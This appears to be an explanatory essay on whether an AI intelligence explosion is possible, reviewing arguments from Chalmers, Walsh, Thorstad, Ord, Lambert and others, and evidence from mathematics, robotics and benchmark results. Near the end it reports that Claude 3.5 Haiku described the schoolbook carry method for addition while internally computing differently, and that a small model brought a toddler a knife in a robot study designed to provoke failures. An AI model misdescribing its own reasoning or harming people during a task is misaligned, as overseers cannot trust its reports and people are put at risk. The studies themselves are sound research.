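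Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is almost arbitrary. They say that people with pen and paper can in principle compute any computable function, which would include functions that nobody could learn from examples. For instance, if someone encrypted messages with a secret key, no learning method could work out how to encrypt the next one. Guerzhoy replies that it isn't obvious that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their minds, and that a task isn't interesting if it is unlearnable only because the data omit the key. Another person couldn't predict the encrypted message either, so a machine that failed to predict it would not fall short of human ability.

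Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Dr. Ingenia's task gives a lower bound on the difficulty of real engineers' task, because real engineers have to work with messy data. Her perfect data and low standard do make her task easier, but she also needs a method that works for every distribution, which real engineers don't. Her task is therefore not necessarily easier than theirs. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that machines can learn human behaviour, only that the proof leaves the question open.

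Guerzhoy's criticism appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof. A later workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language, then their appearance on Earth was exponentially unlikely, unless the usual assumptions about intractable problems are wrong. This argument isn't conclusive because, as Shulman and Bostrom pointed out, we would observe such an event even if it were extremely rare. It also doesn't directly contradict van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem is about learning from samples of human behaviour, and evolution produced human beings without such samples.

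### What a proof against one kind of replication leaves possible

A machine might copy the brain's mechanism, match all human behaviour, or match only useful performance, such as skill at AI research. A perfect copy of every kind of human brain would match all human behaviour, and a machine that matched all human behaviour would do AI research as well as people do. So a proof that no machine could do AI research would also rule out the first two. But even if nobody could copy a brain, a different kind of machine might still behave like a person, and even if no machine could match all human behaviour, one might still do AI research.

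Most of these arguments have a target that is more demanding than AI research, so each needs a further premise to count against the forecast:

| Argument | Target | Further premise needed to rule out an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | Copying the mechanism | Only a copy of the brain could do AI research |
| Lucas | Matching all human behaviour | AI research depends on the truths that a machine can't prove |
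| Van Rooij and colleagues | Matching all human behaviour, at least roughly | A machine must behave like people to do AI research |
| Penrose | Useful performance, if it depends on understanding | AI research needs this understanding, and people can't build a device that has it |
| Bringsjord's main argument | Performance far above the human level | Superintelligence must be at a higher computational level |

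The distinction is easiest to see in chess. A program has to reproduce a club player's blunders to predict her moves, but not to win. Even if van Rooij and colleagues had proved that no program could feasibly learn to play like a person, their proof would not have ruled out AlphaZero, which learned only from its own games.

Van Rooij and colleagues apply their conclusion to reasoning and problem-solving as well as to human behaviour as a whole, since these abilities are also open-ended. They add that modelling one ability at a time would not get around the theorem, because putting the pieces together would be intractable. But a machine can look for a better training algorithm without solving problems as people do, by running the new algorithm and measuring whether the resulting system performs better.

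## Critics who grant capable machines but doubt the human-level threshold or runaway growth

Some critics accept that machines can match human abilities but doubt that anything special happens when they reach the human level, or that each improvement will keep leading to the next quickly enough for runaway growth. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) predicted that AI would exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but argued that runaway growth is improbable. An intelligence explosion depends on how soon each improvement follows the last, and an engineer doesn't learn this by measuring whether a new training algorithm works better than the old one.

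### Whether the human level is a tipping point

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that human-level AI would lead quickly to AI above the human level. Walsh questions why the human level should be the tipping point. Intelligence runs along a spectrum from cockroaches through mice to people, and people vary too, so it isn't clear whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. Walsh expects AI to show that human intelligence is nothing special, much as Copernicus showed that the universe doesn't revolve around the Earth and Darwin showed that we differ little from the apes. He allows that there may be a tipping point at some other level.

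The history is only suggestive, since a species can be ordinary in most respects and exceptional in one. Defenders of the singularity reply that people are the only creatures that can design new intelligence. Walsh objects that this assumes the conclusion, because nobody knows whether we are intelligent enough to design a machine that could start an intelligence explosion.

The human level matters for a more modest reason. People do most of the difficult research that improves AI, and raising and training a researcher takes decades. Once a machine can do the job, a company can get more researchers by buying more chips. The relevant threshold is therefore a working AI researcher's skill at AI research, not the average person's intelligence. Machines may also reach that level one task at a time, so there may be no single day when they cross it.

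Walsh borrows another example from Vinge, a dog that thinks faster but still can't play chess, to argue that faster chips won't bring greater intelligence by themselves. The example also suggests some kind of threshold. A physicist who could do a year's thinking in a day would get a great deal done, but a machine may have to be able to do research at all before it is worth speeding up.

### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

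The idea of a human level assumes that we can measure people and machines on the same scale. Chalmers reports an objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replies that a human-centred measure will at least capture something we care about, so an intelligence explosion on that measure would still be enormously significant. He adds that the argument may also work with a less human-centred measure.

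This answers the worry that the conclusion would be trivial, but it doesn't help show that the conclusion is true. For instance, we care about charm, and any measure of it would be human-centred, but that gives us no reason to expect charming machines to design machines more charming than themselves.

Other critics doubt that there is any general intelligence to measure. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Chollet regards a brain as one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and he thinks our surroundings, rather than our brains, currently limit our intelligence. Yampolskiy similarly claims that human beings are not general intelligences. If they are right, "human-level general intelligence" is a poor description of anything, but the forecast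 doesn't need the concept, since Chalmers's other version mentions only particular abilities such as programming.

Chollet's remark about surroundings is a more serious objection to runaway growth. If a researcher's output depends mostly on her laboratory, her colleagues and the state of her field, making her more intelligent may not help much. Machines absorb a good deal of human culture from the text they learn from, but they would still have to wait for experiments and factories.

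Someone can also deny that intelligence is one quantity and still expect an intelligence explosion. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call intelligence "high-dimensional and relational". They think the idea of a single huge mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong, and expect an explosion that is "plural, social, and deeply entangled" with people.

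### The proportionality thesis

Suppose that we can measure intelligence well enough. Chalmers's argument then depends on the proportionality thesis, his assumption that design ability grows at least in proportion to intelligence. Chalmers himself lists three ways in which it might fail:

- There may be an upper limit to intelligence.
- Returns may diminish, so that a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.
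- Intelligence may not correlate well with the ability to design.

If the first machine scores 110 where we score 100, the second case goes as follows:

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 4 | 146.4 | 119.9 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 20 | 673 | 121.4 |
| Any number | No limit | Never more than 121.4 |

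An endless series of these machines would raise intelligence by only about 21% in total, barely more than two generations of steady 10% gains would. But shrinking gains don't always lead to a ceiling. If the gains were 10%, then a half of 10%, a third of 10%, a quarter of 10% and so on, intelligence would eventually pass any given level, though doubling it would take more than 600 generations.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already require each generation to gain at least some fixed amount. This is correct, but the disagreement then becomes whether such a series of machines is possible. Chalmers concedes that he has no knockdown argument, and says the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*,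 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a more committed defender, also identifies the returns on reinvested intelligence as the key issue.

Chalmers has the stronger argument about upper limits. Walsh points out that physics constrains any thinking machine, that some problems are intractable for every computer, and that intelligence may have limits of its own, much as brain size seems to limit the size of the social groups primates can manage. He admits that there's no reason to think we are near any such limit, but sees little reason to think it must be far above us. Chalmers would find it extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the best that computation can do. Even if it had, he says, machines could still gain from being faster and more numerous. A being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in years would be at least as far beyond us as we are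 beyond a dog.

Diminishing returns are harder for him to dismiss. He argues that a more intelligent designer will think of new methods, and so might keep making progress after small improvements to an old method run out. Walsh cites a reply from Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft. Allen thought that scientists need more specialised knowledge the deeper they go into a natural system, which he called the "complexity brake". If so, better methods may become harder to find as designers become more intelligent.

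Walsh's favourite objection is that the forecast confuses being intelligent at a task with being able to improve one's intelligence at it. A program that learns to recognise speech doesn't thereby get better at designing learning algorithms, and in 2016 he could say that any improvements in deep learning had come from people. That is no longer true. Ord lists AI systems that have found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Walsh's distinction still holds, though, because these systems had to be good at AI research in particular.

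### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the assumption that they will then become orders of magnitude more intelligent at an accelerating rate.

Thorstad stresses that the growth would have to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from that period implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad gives five reasons to think that growth in AI will slow down too.

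Thorstad first argues that claims of very rapid growth in machine intelligence are extraordinary and need correspondingly strong evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad's demand is fair, but it is a weaker objection to Chalmers, who allows decades for the step from AI+ to superintelligence. By Thorstad's own arithmetic, doubling every two years would bring a thousandfold gain in twenty years.

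Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research yielded more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount yielded less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but by 2014 each doubling took about eighteen times as much research as in 1971.

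Defenders of runaway growth can accept that research gets harder, since the growth equation already includes a term for this. Their argument requires the supply of researchers to grow faster than the difficulty, and the chip example gives it some support. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their numbers could have grown far more than eighteenfold. But they would still have needed factories and test equipment, so the example doesn't show that progress in chip design would have exploded.

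Those factories are an example of Thorstad's third reason, bottlenecks. However fast the software improves, somebody has to mine materials, build plants and generate power. He says a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, which seems too strong. If a bottleneck limited research to a hundred times its current speed, a year would still bring a century's worth of progress. Davidson and colleagues also found, as did Tadepalli, that bottlenecks need not stop growth from accelerating if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

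Thorstad's fourth reason is that growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser circuits overheat, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Chalmers counts a shortage of resources as a defeater, so a halt of this kind wouldn't contradict his conclusion. But a conclusion with many likely defeaters has little predictive value. A better reply is that software running on existing chips can still improve, which is the basis of Forethought's forecast of a software explosion.

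Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey that found exponential increases in computing power brought only linear performance gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence had grown as fast as transistor counts, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972, which few people would believe.

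Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) considers what would happen to an intelligence explosion if a machine improved at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. A machine that scores 1,000,000 would improve only twice as fast as one that scores 1,000, so growth would be barely faster than linear. CITP finds it very plausible that designing machines is like chess in this respect, but says that nobody can know for sure.

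The weakness of this evidence is that it depends on the choice of scale. As Ord's chess example showed, progress that is linear on one scale may be exponential on another. Thorstad invites anyone who dislikes his measures to supply a better one and explain why more intelligence on that measure should bring proportionately more design ability. That request is reasonable, but it is just as hard to meet for someone who wants to prove that growth will be slow.

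Thorstad also examines the arguments for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supported it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He said that a relatively small difference in design ability led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before the easy ideas had run out. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. And the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person may not have been small. These criticisms seem right, and they leave Chalmers with very little evidence that proportionality would last for many generations.

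Bostrom offers more detail. In his model,

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If optimisation power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets faster growth by supposing that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. Doubling the system's intelligence then doubles the effort and halves the recalcitrance, so progress becomes four times as fast.

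Bostrom justifies this by supposing that computers have doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort devoted to them stayed roughly constant. Thorstad answers that the effort rose enormously, and that capacity isn't the same as intelligence. With both corrections, the history of computing suggests that recalcitrance has been rising. This undermines Bostrom's argument for the 18-month curve, but an explosion could still happen if effort rose faster than recalcitrance.

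### How long each round takes

Bostrom's curve has a vertical asymptote, meaning that it passes every finite level before a certain date. Ord asks what properties a feedback loop would need to produce one. AI improves in rounds, whereas differential equations treat progress as continuous. In each round, researchers, human or artificial, design a system, train it and use it to help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

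In his model, capability has a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

A finite number of finite gains can't take capability past every level, and neither can infinitely many gains with a finite total. But if infinitely many rounds happen before a certain date and their gains have no finite total, capability passes every level by that date.

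How fast a system's capability grows depends heavily on how long each round of improvement takes. For example, two imaginary systems might both start with a capability of 2. One squares its capability every year. The other gains only one point per round, but its first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before.

| Rounds completed | Squaring, one year per round | Adding 1, ever shorter rounds |
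|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 after 1 year | 3 after 6 months |
| 2 | 16 after 2 years | 4 after 9 months |
| 3 | 256 after 3 years | 5 after 10.5 months |
| 10 | About 10³⁰⁸ after 10 years | 12 after 11.99 months |
| Infinitely many | Never happens | Past every level by 12 months |

The squaring system gains far more per round than the other system, but only the other system has an asymptote, a date at which growth reaches infinity. Since the squaring system still grows faster than any exponential, growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. This never happens in the usual growth equation, and other continuous equations, such as dA/dt = A log A, allow it only in a narrow range. Once Ord takes the length of the rounds into account, faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote becomes the normal result of accelerating improvement.

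Faster computers could shorten each round of improvement. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who keep Moore's law going and run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes them two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so they reach infinite speed after four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could shrink towards zero. Replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips might take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but changing only that software would probably soon stop helping. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly predicts the shortest delays in software and the longest in chip production, which requires building new factories.

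Ord thinks it plausible that as machines take over the research, the rounds will get shorter and growth will speed up. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would then settle into a very fast exponential and eventually level off. He also warns against extrapolating from a few measurements. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the start of a vertical asymptote, but if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the curve would never have one.

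This result counts against a singularity in which intelligence goes to infinity, a very strict sense of the term that Chalmers set aside. Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require that, and Walsh notes that many advocates argue only for exponential growth. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which wouldn't change the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year and could be dangerous.

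### Losses in the loop

Some recent critics base their arguments on how AI companies work. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that models have become central to building their successors. But he thinks runaway growth requires a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, each improvement leads to a bigger one, and nothing is lost along the way. He expects enough friction to make progress look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

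One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while a leading model has to be good at many things at once. A model that scores better isn't always more useful to its users. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in gaining it without making the model worse at something else.

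Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four, and some can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few people could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, as Salvaggio argued too, and this would limit returns whether a human or an AI assigned the tasks. The last source of friction, which Lambert considers minor, is that people decide who gets the computers, and no company will hand over billions of dollars' worth without supervision.

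Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, takes nearly the opposite view of the research itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes passages in which Patel says that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI has recently excelled, because machines can check their results, practise thousands of times and connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most.

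Lambert and Patel disagree mainly about whether a program can check the qualities that make one model better than another. A program can clearly check the speed of a training run. Lambert's example of models that score well but disappoint their users is evidence that a program often can't check such qualities, though an intelligence explosion might make a lot of progress through improvements that are easy to check.

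In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam estimates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If a loop sustains itself when each 1% improvement leads to another 1% improvement, then a 1% improvement now leads to a further improvement of only 0.1% to 0.2%. Later gains keep shrinking by the same factor, so the loop makes an initial gain 11% to 25% larger in total.

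Naam's reasons, as Smith summarises them, are that AI can automate only short stretches of the research process, that each gain in capability yields a smaller speed-up than the last, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power, and that there is no sign yet that progress is accelerating. The last claim was already in dispute two months later. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an explosion is likely, found that progress had accelerated, though each step was increasingly expensive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found an acceleration at Anthropic and guessed that AI was responsible for most of it. But METR used Anthropic's internal measure of capability and data that aren't public, and whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it.

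Naam's figure describes the loop as it is now, but its strength can change, just as a pile of uranium too small to sustain a chain reaction can sustain one once more is added. If machines take over longer stretches of research, a 1% gain may come to yield much more than 0.2%. Naam admits that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people tend to skip steps when they argue from machines that do research tasks to an intelligence explosion. Delegating a task to a machine isn't the same as automating it, automating every task doesn't automate the whole process, and an automated process needn't bring faster progress. He cites programming as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster.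 He expects people to keep doing the work that connects the tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He also worries that if everyone does research with similar models, their ideas will become more alike, so that individual researchers produce more while their field advances more slowly. The software industry's experience shows that a machine can take over most of the visible work without causing a sudden jump in results, though the first year or so in one industry is weak evidence about the long run.

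### Why a perfect replica might not be enough

If engineers built a perfect replica of a human mind, with every human ability, the brain's own way of working and a rich inner life, the result would be one more person. Billions of people already exist, and they haven't set off an intelligence explosion by improving themselves. Walsh points out that we find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general. Scores on intelligence tests have risen by about three points per decade, and Chalmers calculates that 300 years at this rate would add 90 points, which is a long way from superintelligence.

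A teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since training teachers is itself a kind of teaching, the teacher argued, such a person could produce colleagues who were better still, and an explosion in teaching would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers finds the comparison instructive. We don't know how to train a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The brain's limited capacity may also make diminishing returns inevitable.

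He adds that a defender can say that designing AI is different, because people can copy a program in minutes, run it on faster hardware and change any part of it, which they can't do with a teacher. But a defender who says this concedes that human abilities aren't sufficient for a singularity, since the copying and editing also have to keep producing improvements for long enough. A replica of a person would be easy to copy because it was software, and a program that thought in a completely alien way would be just as easy to copy. Doubts about growth apply equally to both machines, so someone who shares all of Thorstad's doubts still has to decide on other grounds whether a singularity would require machines that replicate human abilities.

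## Evidence on whether machines match humans by human means

One can test whether matching human performance requires human mechanisms by examining the machines that already match it. By late 2026, researchers had plenty of evidence about what such machines can do but much less about how they do it, because checking an answer is easier than finding out how a large neural network reached it.

### Three results in mathematics

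People have long thought of mathematics as a matter of insight, and mathematicians can check a proof no matter who or what wrote it.

The invariant subspace problem is about linear operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space while keeping straight lines straight and the origin fixed. When a globe spins, the points on its axis stay on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum mechanics, has a closed invariant subspace other than the origin alone and the whole space.

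*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts how experts went wrong on the invariant subspace problem. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes, then withdrew it because of a gap. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had helped show that the answer is no for a more general class of spaces, announced a proof that it was yes for Hilbert spaces.

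The answer is no. An internal research version of Claude found a counterexample on 14 November 2026, and Anthropic published the five-page proof on 2 December. Claude's operator is the limit of a series of simpler operators, built from blocks that act on increasingly large finite-dimensional spaces. Nine days before finding the proof, Claude read a construction from an OpenAI result on an easier, related problem. That construction keeps its blocks separate, whereas Claude's links copies of the same block through small disturbances. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the wording.

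Anthropic also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. The computer can't check whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant, so a person has to read it. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) did this and found that the statement is about Hilbert spaces, not the more general spaces where mathematicians already knew the answer. The audit also rebuilt the proof, and three separate proof checkers accepted it.

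The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn several numbers into several others. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. According to the conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can undo the first. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in July 2026. monkfrom.earth's *A Mathematician Used Claude Fable to Find a Counterexample* explains that its three polynomials in three variables have a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet send three different inputs to the same output. No map can undo this one, because that output could have come from any of the three inputs. Anyone with algebra software can check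 the counterexample, but doing so doesn't show how much of the search Alpöge did and how much Claude did.

The third result came from an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee gave the problem to an unreleased version of Claude. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proportion of zeros that mathematicians can prove to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Its first session produced 650 ideas, none of which worked. In the second, it coordinated about 60 subagents and downloaded 54 papers. Humans mainly contributed the task and, according to Anthropic, some encouraging prompts when Claude was sceptical of its own finding. Claude also wrote a Lean version of the proof. The bound is already obsolete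 because Alpöge, working with Claude, has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, as *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions.

These results leave little doubt that machines can do mathematics at the highest level, however one defines insight. They are weaker evidence about how machines do it. The finished proofs are ordinary mathematics, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a walkthrough of the invariant subspace construction for human readers. The search looks less familiar, though the difference may be mostly speed and numbers. Few people try 650 ideas on one problem, but a mathematician might try that many in a career with students' help. The process that produces each idea inside the model could be like human thought or quite unlike it.

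Machines sometimes follow human methods closely. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks, using a plan close to Andrew Wiles's original proof. The agents reproduced the steps of Wiles's argument, but this doesn't mean that they reproduced the thinking that led him to it.

### Tasks that need a body

In the 1980s Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving. This is still partly true. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes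 and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got five dishes into the rack, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

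People who can add on an abacus can nearly always put a shirt in a washing machine. If language models had copied the whole human mind, they would probably have roughly the same combination of abilities as people. The mismatch between their abilities and ours is some evidence that they haven't, though a clumsy simulated hand could explain part of it.

Other tests showed the same weakness. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a contest between four general models and programs built specially for robots. The general models were better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a specialised program at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot without trouble. A one-sentence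 instruction was enough to supply the kind of practical know-how that Dreyfus thought people get from having bodies.

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, compared how Claude models behaved in written scenarios and when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, but the results show that a model can fail to act on knowledge it demonstrates in writing.

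Such gaps may not last. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best system could reliably do 25% of the tasks on five robot benchmarks, meaning at least four times in five. Three months later, the best system could do 43%. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's rankings, ahead of every system designed for robots, but most of the tasks that Playground tracks on real robots remain unsolved.

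Driverless cars have got further. In Waymo's published analyses, its cars have considerably fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The cars don't drive by human means, since they measure distances with lasers and radar and rely on detailed maps. Some of their failures are not very human either. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because some cars had driven past stopped school buses with their lights flashing. The same month, many of the cars stopped when a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights. They were designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and the surge of requests caused delays.

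A human driver who had never seen a dead traffic light would probably edge forward and watch the other drivers. A self-driving car can be safer than a person on average and still lack this ability to handle unfamiliar situations. Whether that matters to an intelligence explosion depends on how often research requires the same ability.

### Learning in unfamiliar situations

ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar games and no instructions, addresses this more directly. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* reported that at its launch in March 2026, people scored 100% and the best AI scored 0.26%. Faisal reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with software that preserves its reasoning between moves. With the organisers' standard software, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with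 the reasoning-preserving software and 49.8% with the standard software.

The number of actions also matters, because a machine could eventually solve many games by trying everything. ARC Prize reported in September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that the original GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), ARC Prize revised five of its figures for Astra after publication, so the 96% is less certain than the scores. But a model that used anywhere near that few actions can't have relied on blind trial and error.

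*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a game-playing system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard while running an openly available language model on a single graphics card. The system makes a few moves to test a guess about the rules. It then records in files which rules it has confirmed, which guesses it has ruled out, and any scripts that may be useful again. Nobody trained it on the test games, and everything it learns about a game is in those files or in the text it is currently processing.

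This description leaves out where the method's guesses come from, which is where an outside observer would find it hardest to tell a human mechanism from a different one. The steps it does include sound very human, since a careful person with a notebook would also test guesses and cross out the wrong ones.

### How models reach their answers

One way to compare a machine's methods with a human's is to examine its internal computation. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable substitute for part of the network, used it to follow how internal features influenced one another, and tested their conclusions by altering features in the original model. They found that the model combines two parallel paths to get 95, one that estimates the size of the sum and another that determines only that a number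 ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of this method in the model's internal computations. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do addition on its own. A model's human-sounding account of its method is therefore poor evidence that it used a human method.

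The real method does partly resemble human thinking. People also estimate sums, and most adults know without calculating that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Psychologists have also known for decades that people misdescribe their own thinking. Lindsey and colleagues established that a machine can give the right answer by a method other than the one its teachers describe. However, their technique gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and adding two-digit numbers is much simpler than producing a research-level proof.

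Some of a model's written reasoning helps it with later steps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first. Unlike the explanation of the sum, which came after the answer and played no part in producing it, the reasoning that Sol kept must have helped with later moves. This shows that the text is useful, but not that it faithfully describes the computation behind each move.

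GPT-6 Astra goes further by inventing its own shorthand. It writes down a game's mechanics as logical rules, tracks the state of play in compressed notation, and uses these to plan. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he calls this "extraordinarily" vindicating. He thinks the main unknown is how robust the ability is, and regrets that scientists don't yet know much about how the system works. If he is right that people also reason with such models, Astra and people share a general strategy, but many different mechanisms could carry it out.

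Marcel Binz and colleagues designed the language model Centaur to behave like people, mistakes included, and published it in *Nature* in July 2025. They started with Llama 3.1, an open language model made by Meta, and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In a typical experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and learns which pays better. Centaur had to predict each choice from the transcript up to that point.

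Binz and colleagues then tested the model on participants whose data they had held back. It predicted their choices better than psychologists' specialised models in nearly every experiment. Its predictions also remained accurate after some changes to the tasks, such as a new cover story. Although nobody had trained it on brain scans, its internal activity predicted people's brain activity better after the training than before.

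Critics replied that good prediction doesn't show a shared mechanism. Someone with a century of harbour records can predict the tides without knowing that the moon causes them. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues supported the objection with tests outside Centaur's usual range. People can typically repeat about seven digits from memory, but Centaur could repeat 256, which a model with a human-like short-term memory would have had trouble doing. It could also give reaction times of one millisecond, too fast for any human nervous system.

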